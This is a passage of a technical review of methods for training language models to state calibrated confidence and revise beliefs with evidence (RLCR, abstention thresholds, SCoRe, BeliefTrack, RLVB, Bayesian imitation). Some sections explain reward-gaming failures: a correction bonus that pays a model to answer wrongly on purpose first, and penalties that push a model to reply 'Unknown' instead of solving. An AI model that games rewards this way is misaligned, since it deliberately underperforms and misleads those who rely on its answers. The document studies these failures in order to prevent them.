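| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA discrimination | ECE elsewhere | Discrimination elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
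| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| The same, using token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 while reducing accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar questions, training for correctness alone left the model worse calibrated than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's error. That still left an average gap of 21 points between stated confidence and accuracy, so users could not rely on the trained model's percentages outside HotpotQA.

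Other methods achieved some of the same improvement. The separate classifier was a second copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and fell behind mainly in discrimination on unfamiliar questions. In a parallel experiment on maths problems, both had an ECE of 0.10, and the classifier discriminated better, at 0.78 against 0.67. Token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers slightly better than RLCR on HotpotQA, although they were far too high. Because the classifier, like RLCR, learned from an answer key, its success supports training on a signal checked against correct answers. It counts only against the stronger claim that the model giving the answer must receive that signal itself.

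### The same invitation to doubt, with and without the reward

RLCR gives the model both a new reward and a prompt to examine its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of the two by giving the prompt to the model rewarded only for correctness and removing it from the RLCR model.

| Training reward | Asked to analyse its uncertainty? | HotpotQA ECE | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
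| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

This comparison is one of the most direct tests of whether a doubt marker needs a training signal. On familiar questions, prompting the model trained only on correctness to doubt itself reduced its error by 3 points, while training with the new reward, RLCR, reduced error by 28 points even without that prompt. The written analysis helped both models, but it roughly doubled the length of the RLCR model's responses, from 113 tokens to 249.

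The researchers also looked for contradictions. When a model gives different answers to the same question across samples and only one can be right, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar questions they were often higher, so the model was still confident in answers that exclude each other, though less so than the correctness-only model.

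To improve the model's uncertainty analyses, the researchers trained it to imitate 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1 before starting the reinforcement learning. Discrimination on maths rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the imitation training erased some of the model's earlier knowledge.

### Penalties that make abstention pay

A developer may want the model to withhold doubtful answers instead of labelling them. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the rule in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is:

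*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only when *p*, the chance of being right, is above the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. When *t* is zero, mistakes carry no penalty. This is the correctness-only reward, under which guessing always raises the expected score.

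Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model on this rule directly. They drew a random threshold for each training question and told the model what it was, hoping a single model would learn to be cautious or bold on request. But the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold, declined too many questions even when mistakes carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at the strictest threshold. They attribute these failures to the noise that random thresholds add to training.

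Their second method removes the threshold from the prompt. The model writes an answer with a confidence *q*, and a simple rule outside the model withholds the answer if *q* is below *t*. The reward is then the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To keep the penalties finite, the researchers rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1, which leaves the break-even point at *t*. The averages are:

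right answer: *q* + (*q* − *q*²) = 2*q* − *q*²

wrong answer: −*q* + (*q* − *q*²) = −*q*²

In each line, the first term comes from the thresholds below *q*, where the system answers, and the bracketed term comes from those above *q*, where it abstains. The result is exactly the RLCR reward. Writing "80%" is therefore equivalent to answering under every threshold up to 80% and abstaining under the rest. This is also why a confidence figure is more useful than a trained refusal, since a hospital and a pub quiz can apply different thresholds to the same model.

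### How behaviourally calibrated training performed

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with this reward. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, its smoothed ECE fell to 0.032, compared with 0.223 for a copy trained on correctness alone. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.877 to 0.955, and accuracy did not fall. On a set of 100 harder problems, smoothed ECE fell from 0.560 to 0.177. The small model also had better discrimination than GPT-5 on this set (0.902 against 0.706), although it solved under 40% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 68%. But GPT-5 was only prompted to state its confidence, while the small model had been trained on similar problems to state it accurately.

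The researchers then tested the model on obscure factual questions, which it had not trained on. It answered only 5.8% correctly, but training reduced its calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459 and raised its discrimination from 0.561 to 0.704. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. Some of it clearly carried over from maths to facts, but the model did not learn a general skill of calibration, because its confidence was still off by 46 points.

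They also found that the critic, a second network their training algorithm uses to predict the reward a response will earn, can give a good confidence estimate without the model having to state one. The critic learns by minimising squared error against that reward, so it in effect trains on the Brier score. Its calibration error on the 100 hard problems was 0.061, the lowest of all, but on the factual questions it was 0.665, much worse than that of the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues' classifier had a milder version of this weakness, doing well on familiar questions but worse on others. They suggest that a model producing both the answer and the confidence can reuse what it worked out while solving the problem.

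A long solution may contain one bad step among many good ones, so Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step, although the answer key covered only the final answer. They tried two ways to combine the step confidences into one for the whole solution. Multiplying them can give a suitably low result for a solution that is probably wrong even when the model is overconfident in every step, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. Taking the lowest gives a low result only if the model assigns low confidence to at least one step. In a test where GPT-5 judged the steps, the model trained with the lowest confidence separated good steps from bad ones better than the one trained with multiplication, at 0.788 against 0.741.

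### Scoring something other than one figure

RLCR scores one number beside one answer, while other methods also use a check but score something different. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary fine-tuning without any reward. The model answers maths problems several times, and a checker marks the answers. Right answers become examples to imitate. All the answers, right and wrong, are also used to train a second task, in which the model reads an answer and says "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This second task trains on log loss, but the failure described earlier doesn't arise, because the answers are already fixed when the model judges them and it gains nothing by having written a bad one.

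Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, score agreement among sampled answers instead of a written confidence figure. They found that a model trained with RLCR gave different confidence figures in responses that contained the same answer, so the figure partly reflected the wording of the response. Their method, CSR, samples eight answers to each question. In addition to the reward for correctness, a right answer earns a bonus equal to the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns a bonus equal to the share that disagree. If five answers are right and three are wrong, each right answer earns a bonus of 4/7. Each wrong answer earns 5/7 if all three make the same mistake, and 1 if they make three different ones. Training thus teaches the model to give consistent answers when it is right and varied answers when it is wrong,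 and a system can then estimate the model's confidence from how much its answers vary.

The agreement score must be combined with the correctness reward for the same reason as the Brier score. If *a* is the share of right answers and the wrong ones all differ, the average agreement score is *a*² + (1 − *a*), which is 1 both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on agreement alone, its accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples. Adding correctness with equal weight gives 1 + *a*², which rises with accuracy just as *p*² does under RLCR.

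In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues ask a model for three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who was coughing blood, their model wrote tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidence figures. Readers can see which other answers to consider, as well as how much to doubt each one, which they couldn't learn from a single answer with low confidence.

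*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a second figure, *r*, for the model's confidence in its reasoning. The reward falls with the squared gap between *q* and *r* when the answer is right, and with *r*² when it is wrong. This is meant to stop the model from expressing high confidence in an answer when it has low confidence in the reasoning behind it.

The experiments differ too much for a ranking. Each row compares a method with the alternative that its own researchers tested.

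| Method | What it scores | Test and comparison | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiCaR | A yes-or-no verdict on a finished answer | Qwen3-8B on maths, against training on right solutions only | 0.179 to 0.131 | 0.710 to 0.797 |
| CSR | Agreement among sampled answers | Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, against RLCR | 0.163 to 0.108 | 0.702 to 0.834 |
| Several answers | One figure for each of three answers | Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, first answer only, against RLCR | 0.02 to 0.01 | – |
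| RL-ARC | Confidence in the reasoning and in the answer | Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar questions, against RLCR | 0.22 to 0.17 | 0.66 to 0.69 |

### What the variants gain and lose

EpiCaR's results depended on model size. In the two smallest models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, discrimination improved but calibration got worse. For the 1.7-billion model, ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.297. Yeom and colleagues attribute the smallest models' poor results to limited capacity. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, by contrast, ECE fell from 0.382 to 0.108, but discrimination barely moved, from 0.562 to 0.568. That model solved fewer than one problem in ten, so lowering its confidence in every answer could greatly improve its calibration.

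Yu and colleagues measured CSR's confidence from 16 samples per question and RLCR's from the figure given in a single response, so CSR's measurement used more information. CSR's advantage over an untrained model measured in the same way is therefore better evidence than the comparison with RLCR. For Llama, the ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.108 and discrimination rose from 0.747 to 0.834, and four other ways of calculating confidence from the samples gave similar improvements in nearly every case. A practical drawback of CSR is that a single answer shows no sign of doubt, so someone has to run the model repeatedly and compare the results.

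Asking for several answers worked well on diagnosis, where more than one condition could count as correct, but the first answer on the list was right less often than a single-answer model's (43% against 55%). On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, it made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.31 for the first answer compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to make its three confidence figures add up to 100%. Fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been far lower. The reward, a proper scoring rule, penalised this tendency, but the model seldom produced other totals during training and so had little chance to learn better ones.

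RL-ARC's formula is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer's confidence. If both added penalties have a weight of 1, a model with probability *p* of being right earns the most reward by stating a confidence of *p*/(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)), so a model with an even chance should write 40%. Lee and Lee's ablation suggests that this downward pull does not explain the method's success on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the best confidence to state is still *p* for the answer and zero for the reasoning, yet this version had the lowest error, 0.15 compared with RLCR's 0.20 for the same 7-billion-parameter model. Its discrimination was 0.53, hardly above chance. Perhaps a model that learns to state low confidence in its reasoning also states lower confidence in its answers, which would improve calibration without identifying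 the errors.

### Which choices in the reward matter

The July 2026 comparison tested 13 rewards on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and some of them on two other models. The table shows the share of right answers after training. The last two columns are for HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed. The easy questions kept all the relevant text, and the hard ones lost both relevant paragraphs.

| Reward | Big-Math, medium | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
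|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 74.8% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 75.2% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 74.3% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

The balance between the two parts of the reward mattered more than the choice of scoring rule. If the Brier penalty is doubled to stress calibration, an answer with an honest confidence of *p* earns 2*p*² − *p* on average. This is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the model does better to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. On DeepMath, where the model was usually wrong, it stopped solving problems. On HotpotQA, it lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than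 half of those to hard ones. In some runs, the model ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy barely fell on Big-Math, where the model was usually right, so testing on that dataset alone would not have revealed the problem.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* also proves that every safe reward is an average of abstention penalties over thresholds, like the one Wu and colleagues derived, plus an optional bonus for being right. Choosing a reward therefore means choosing how much weight each threshold gets. Every strictly proper reward is highest on average when the model writes the true probability, but these rewards differ in how much they fall when it writes another figure. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. With RLCR, writing either 90% or 50% lowers the average reward by 0.04 relative to writing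 70%. With a reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated probability, writing 90% lowers it by about 0.13 and writing 50% by about 0.05.

This difference should not matter to a model that finds the best confidence figure, but real models don't always find it. In the experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less confident models, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident ones. A developer of a medical system might reasonably prefer a heavier penalty. Even a safe formula can give a poor result, however. The reward in the example just given passes the test for safe rewards, yet accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems fell to 22.6%, from 39.4% with the correctness-only reward.

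All these rewards have trouble with questions that have no good answer. If the text needed to answer is missing, a model could write "not enough information" at 100% confidence or offer a guess at nearly 0%, and comparing confidence with accuracy doesn't settle which response is better. Under RLCR, the reward depends on the answer key. If the key counts "not enough information" as correct, the first response earns 1 and the second about 0. If the key lists only the original answer, the first earns −1 and the second still earns about 0, so the model learns to guess and report almost no confidence.

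## Rewards that make a model revise when the evidence calls for it

Most of the rewards described so far score a single confidence figure for a single answer. Damani and colleagues' model was given all the paragraphs for a question before it answered, so its training never compared its confidence before and after new evidence. Such a reward can teach a model how confident to be on a first reading, but it doesn't directly teach the model how much to change its confidence when it gets new evidence.

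Suppose a model is 70% confident in an answer and then reads a note that is four times as likely to exist if the answer is wrong as if it is right. Bayes' rule divides the odds of being right by four:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (1/4) = 7/12, which is a probability of 7/19, or about 37%

A model that correctly revises to 37% after reading the note has an expected Brier score of 0.23, while one that stays at 70% has 0.34. Ignoring the note therefore worsens the expected score by (0.70 − 0.37)², or about 0.11.

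A correctness-only reward has no such penalty. With only two possible answers, it favours switching once the current answer is less than 50% likely to be right, but the reward is the same whether the model's confidence falls to 49% or to 1%. Each case in the table starts at 70% confidence.

| How much likelier the evidence is if the answer is wrong | Correct new confidence | Answer that a correctness-only reward favours | Brier cost of staying at 70% |
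|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 54% | The old one | 0.03 |
| 4 times | 37% | The other one | 0.11 |
| 20 times | 10% | The other one | 0.35 |

When the evidence is only twice as likely if the old answer is wrong, confidence should fall by 16 points, yet a reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to change anything. With more than two candidates, even the stronger note may not change the best guess. If three rivals share the remaining 63% equally, each has 21%, and the old answer is still the most likely at 37%.

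### Errors that cancel before the final score

A Brier score on the final confidence helps, but it can miss bad revisions along the way. Suppose a second note arrives that is four times as likely to exist if the original answer is right as if it is wrong. The two notes cancel out, and the correct confidence returns to 70%. A model that ignored both notes also ends at 70% and gets the same final score as one that revised correctly twice. Scoring after each note would separate them, because the model that ignored the notes loses 0.11 after the first. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of seven open models over several turns, found that beliefs along the way reveal faulty updating that accuracy on the final turn can miss.

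*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose beliefs drift from the true state of a problem in the middle of a task, which leads them to take uninformative or repetitive steps.

### Rewarding the corrected answer

The simplest way to train a model to revise is to let it answer twice and reward the second answer if it is right. Early results suggested that models needed such training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a doubt marker without training models to respond to it. They asked the models to review their own reasoning without telling them whether it was right. The models often failed to correct their errors and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

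*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method for training a model to correct its own answers. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction to look for errors and answers again, and a checker marks both answers. Simply rewarding both answers can fail to teach correction, because a model can do well by giving its best answer first and repeating it.

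A bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one can reward a model for making mistakes. Suppose a right final answer earns 1 and a correction earns another 0.5. A model that can already solve the problem earns 1 by giving the right answer twice, but 1.5 by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it.

SCoRe's bonus is α × (second answer − first answer), where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If we add the ordinary reward for each answer, the totals are:

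| First answer | Second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The bonus becomes a penalty when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. But if α is above 1, correcting an error still gives a higher total reward than answering correctly both times, so a model that learned from these totals alone could gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose.

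SCoRe's main protection is the order of training. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those the model gave before training. The model therefore has to learn to correct its ordinary mistakes. The second stage rewards both answers and adds the bonus. In SCoRe's maths experiments, the accuracy of the first answers rose, whereas it would have dropped if the model had learned to fail on purpose.

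SCoRe trains a model to revise its answer on a second attempt. The model receives no new evidence between the two attempts and states no probability, so it can't learn from this reward how much a given note should change its confidence.

### What later models have changed

The 2023 finding is a poor guide to current models. Reasoning models often check a draft before committing to it, and they can handle simple evidence well. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case and, separately, for a decision under stated costs. When each case had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high effort made no costly errors.

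With five features, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did make such errors, mostly because their probabilities were off. GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the action that the correct probability called for only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers told it that probability. Long reasoning has therefore improved revision without making it reliable, and a developer who wants to improve it further has to decide whether to train the model's probability estimates, its choice of action based on them, or both.

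### Checking the belief at every turn

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a program can compute the correct belief after every message. In one of its two tasks, the model must find a hidden rule about groups of three numbers. It sees examples such as (3, 8, 1), each labelled as fitting the rule or not, and after each one it lists the candidate rules still possible. In the other, it lists the faults that could explain a series of readings from an electrical circuit.

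The researchers looked for three failures: changing the list when new evidence adds nothing, failing to change it correctly when a message corrects an earlier observation, and giving the right list in a clean conversation but a wrong one after someone adds irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority. Corrections are a demanding test because they can bring back a candidate the model had already ruled out. In a pilot with irrelevant messages on the rule task, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%.

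For training, the reward compares the model's list with the correct one:

reward = number of candidates on both lists / number of candidates on either list

Suppose readings have ruled out four of six possible circuit faults. A model that lists exactly the two remaining faults gets a reward of 1. If it lists one of them and one that has been ruled out, it gets 1/3, because one fault is on both the model's list and the correct list, and three are on at least one of them. A model that lists all six also gets 1/3, so never ruling out a fault earns less than ruling out the right ones.

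Xu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on rules and another on circuits. They tested every model three times on each conversation and counted the conversation as a failure if the model erred in any of the three tests. The table gives the percentage of conversations counted as failures.

| | Rules: no change needed | Rules: correction | Rules: irrelevant pressure | Circuits: no change needed | Circuits: correction | Circuits: irrelevant pressure |
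|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| Prompted to track beliefs | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

The prompt contained instructions to keep a record of valid evidence, check every candidate against it and restore candidates after a correction. This prompt made corrections slightly worse on both tasks. Training on the reward cut failures sharply, including on the task the model had not practised. It also made the model more resistant to irrelevant pressure, although none of the training examples contained any. Scores on general tests of maths and knowledge hardly changed.

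This is good evidence that checking a model at each turn can train it to revise, but the model learns only to list the possible answers, without probabilities. The note in the opening example would leave both answers possible, so the correct list would not change. A model could therefore score perfectly on BeliefTrack without learning to lower its confidence to the correct 37%.

Each training example also gave the model all the observations up to one turn and asked for one list, so the model could learn to work out the answer afresh from the whole history. Li and colleagues suggest that models recover the weight of a belief in a similar way, by rereading. This is enough when the history is short and clearly labelled. But Xu and colleagues point out that real conversations mix corrections with preferences and emotion, and that a model trained to filter out irrelevant messages might also ignore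 legitimate feedback.

### Forecasts as a source of scores

Outside puzzles, developers usually can't compute the correct belief. They can instead wait for a forecasting question to resolve, then use the Brier score to grade every probability the model gave beforehand. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and reported much better calibration.

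This kind of training can teach a model to revise if the model forecasts the same event again after each piece of news, because every revision then affects a score. With only one forecast per question, it trains confidence instead. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that would produce these repeated forecasts. After each search, its language model rewrites a probability, the main evidence on both sides and the questions still to investigate.

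Outcomes are a noisy teacher, however. Suppose the opening example concerned a forecast, so that "right" means that the event happens. These are the Brier penalties for a model that revised to 37% and for one that ignored the news:

| | Event happens (37% of cases) | Event does not happen (63% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised to 37% | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Stayed at 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

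In more than a third of cases, the unrevised forecast scores better than the revised one. The advantage of revising appears only over many questions, and each question may take weeks to resolve.

When a developer knows the correct probability, the reward no longer has to be noisy. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues used the reward 1 − (*q* − *p*)², where *q* is the probability the model states and *p* is the probability the evidence supports. Each time, the model that revised to 37% would earn 1 and the model that stayed at 70% would earn 0.89. This reward favours the same probability as the noisy one, but a single example is enough to identify that probability.

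### Learning from a Bayesian example

Another way to remove the noise is to have a model imitate a program that reasons correctly from the evidence. Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models this way on a flight recommendation task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant sees three flights that differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, recommends one, and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's preferences stay fixed, so each choice is evidence about what the user will want next.

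A Bayesian program solves this by keeping a probability for every possible set of preferences. After each choice, it updates them:

new probability of a set of preferences ∝ probability of the user's choice given those preferences × old probability

The Bayesian program then recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the user. The researchers trained one copy of a model to imitate the program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another to name the flight the user actually preferred. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared the two copies of Gemma-2 9B. The copy trained to imitate the program agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the true answers and 33% expected by chance.

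Models learn better from the program's fallible recommendations than from the true answers. One likely reason is the same noise that affects forecasts. Suppose the evidence so far gives one flight a 60% chance of being the user's favourite and another 40%. The program always recommends the first flight. The true answers name the second flight in 40% of such cases, for reasons the model can't yet know, so training on them pushes the model in conflicting directions.

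Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned to represent the user's preferences or only to copy choices. They trained simple classifiers to predict the user's likely preferences from the models' activations, and the classifiers were more accurate for the imitator. They also replaced part of the activations with a pattern representing a particular preference. If a model relies on these representations, its recommendation should change when the new preference calls for a different flight and otherwise stay the same. The imitator's recommendations followed this rule 77% of the time, while those of the model trained on true answers did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

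The model trained on true answers had useful information that it failed to act on. When the researchers calculated the best flight directly from the beliefs they had read from its activations, agreement with the Bayesian program rose from 69% to 78%. For the imitator, the same calculation added only two points, to 86%, so its remaining errors seem to come mainly from its beliefs. The researchers caution that their classifiers may miss a belief spread over many positions in the text.

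Imitation trained the model's actions after each new piece of evidence, and the model also got better at revising its internal beliefs. Imitation did not train the model to state how confident it was. Both trained models put more probability on their preferred flight than the Bayesian program did, perhaps because they were trained on its recommendations and not its probabilities.

The imitator also doesn't seem to carry a running belief from round to round. When the researchers restricted which parts of the text it could use, agreement fell from 84% to 68% if it had to gather all the evidence in one step, and to 56% if it could only pass along an updated belief. This fits the idea that models reread the evidence, though both restrictions disrupted the model's ordinary method.

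### Separating a wrong belief from a wrong choice

A model can revise its confidence correctly without changing its behaviour to match. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that over long contexts, models sometimes changed their stated beliefs without fully changing their behaviour, and sometimes did the reverse. Sun and colleagues offer a way to measure the two failures separately.

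Return to the model whose confidence should fall from 70% to 37%. Suppose that relying on a wrong answer costs 1 point, and looking the answer up costs 0.4 points in any case. At 70% confidence, relying on the answer has an expected cost of 0.3, so it seems the better choice. At the correct 37%, it has an expected cost of 0.63, and looking the answer up saves 0.23. The total loss then splits into two parts:

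loss from the belief = cost of the action that the stated belief implies − cost of the best action

loss from the choice = cost of the action taken − cost of the action that the stated belief implies

Both formulas use expected costs at the correct probability. The four possible combinations are:

| Stated confidence | Action | Loss from the belief | Loss from the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
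| 37% | Looks it up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | Relies on the answer | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 37% | Relies on the answer | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 70% | Looks it up | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |

Rewarding only the right action would give full marks to a model that claims 70% confidence in an answer but looks it up anyway, and rewarding only the right probability would give full marks to one that correctly states 37% but relies on the answer. Sun and colleagues found both problems in real training. Rewarding only beliefs improved them but not necessarily the decisions, and rewarding only decisions improved those without a matching improvement in beliefs. Training on both improved both, but the gains depended on asking for beliefs and decisions in the same format during testing as in training.

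### Acting on a belief that can be checked

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that answer too early. In one of its games, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent has lifted two without finding it. The agent correctly writes "Possible: cups 2, 4", then often submits cup 4 without looking. When the reward is for the final answer, that guess is rewarded half the time.

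Their method is reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, or RLVB. It works as follows:

1. During training, a simulator that knows the rules of the game computes the exact probability of each answer, given only what the agent has seen.
2. A "teacher" program uses these probabilities to plan ahead and decides how likely it would be to take each possible action.
3. The agent writes several alternative turns from the same position. Each turn earns the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would have taken the same action.
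4. Training makes a turn more likely if it earned more than the others did on average.

With two cups left, lifting either one earns about 0. Submitting cup 4 earns −7.42 whether or not the cylinder is there, because the reward depends on what the evidence justified, and the teacher would guess at that point less than once in a thousand times.

Sin and colleagues trained three models that process images and text, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on new rounds of the training games and on two unfamiliar sets of tasks, visual puzzles and simulated robot errands in kitchens. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, by 17.1 points on average. Training with a reward for the final answer lowered average accuracy by 1.0 or 5.1 points, depending on the algorithm.

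The agents improved because they waited for more evidence. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before training. Untrained models that wrote down their beliefs answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list had several candidates. After training, they answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

The researchers also tested whether rewarding the written belief would produce the same result. The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model.

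| Reward | Training games | Visual puzzles | Kitchen errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the model writes its belief | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| For the belief only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| For the action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| For both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

Rewarding only the belief did not teach the agent when to stop looking, and it hurt performance on the unfamiliar tasks. (That run also omitted a rule that filtered turns by their actions, so the reward was not its only difference from the other runs.) Adding the belief reward to the action reward also hurt performance on the unfamiliar tasks. On the training games, the agent trained with both rewards answered on 95% of turns when its list contained one candidate, even when the evidence still allowed several. The agent trained on actions alone was more careful, answering on 32% of such turns, although that figure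 comes from a run with more training examples.

Prompting the models to reconsider did not work as well as training them. The program that ran the games rejected each agent's first answer and prompted it to check whether it had enough evidence. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on the kitchen errands, but changed it by less than 2 points on the other tests. In the games with cups and similar objects, the untrained models went back for more evidence after only 2% to 17% of these prompts.

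RLVB therefore trains agents to act but hardly improves the other parts of calibrated revision. Over all turns, the agents' lists of candidates were not consistently more accurate than before. When an agent had narrowed its list to one answer and kept looking, it changed from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Wrong answers despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of all games to 10–15%, mostly because agents gathered sufficient evidence more often and then misread it. The method also needs a simulator with known rules, and a list of candidates can't express that one is more likely than another.

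In *ABBEL*, the agent updates a written belief after each observation and must choose its next action from that belief alone, without access to the earlier history. In some tests with untrained models, the belief left out something important and the agent chose worse actions as a result. Reinforcement learning then improved how well the agent wrote and used its beliefs.

### Revising without retraining the model

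Some systems check and revise their beliefs while the language model stays fixed. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that believes a compound is stable up to 120 °C and finds that it breaks down at 100 °C. The system writes down possible explanations and tests them in later tasks or experiments. A rule can guide the agent's plans only after independent tests have supported it, and the system narrows or removes the rule if it finds counterexamples.

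On a benchmark of household tasks, adding learned rules raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.5% to 66.4% and that of GPT-5.4 from 44.8% to 76.1%. The comparison system used the same models and predictions without the rules.

*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar cycle to an AI programmer that improves the software around another model. Before each test, the programmer predicts which tasks its change will help. It then compares the prediction with the results and corrects a file of beliefs. On tasks not used during development, the resulting software had a pass rate 2 to 15 percentage points higher than software written without the file.

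To check whether the file's content mattered, the researchers asked a fresh model to predict the effects of past changes, giving it either the real file, a copy with false conclusions, or no file. It did best with the real file. It also did better with the false copy than with no file, so part of the benefit came from the file's structure.

With these systems, a model can revise well without new training. They still depend on a check against what actually happened, and they store the revised belief in the file or the list of rules. Without that record, the same language model would go back to the belief that the compound is safe at 100 °C.

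## How these training signals can teach the wrong thing

Training against a check makes a model's confidence match the check's verdicts. If the check is often wrong, the confidence will be wrong in the same way.

### Faulty verifiers

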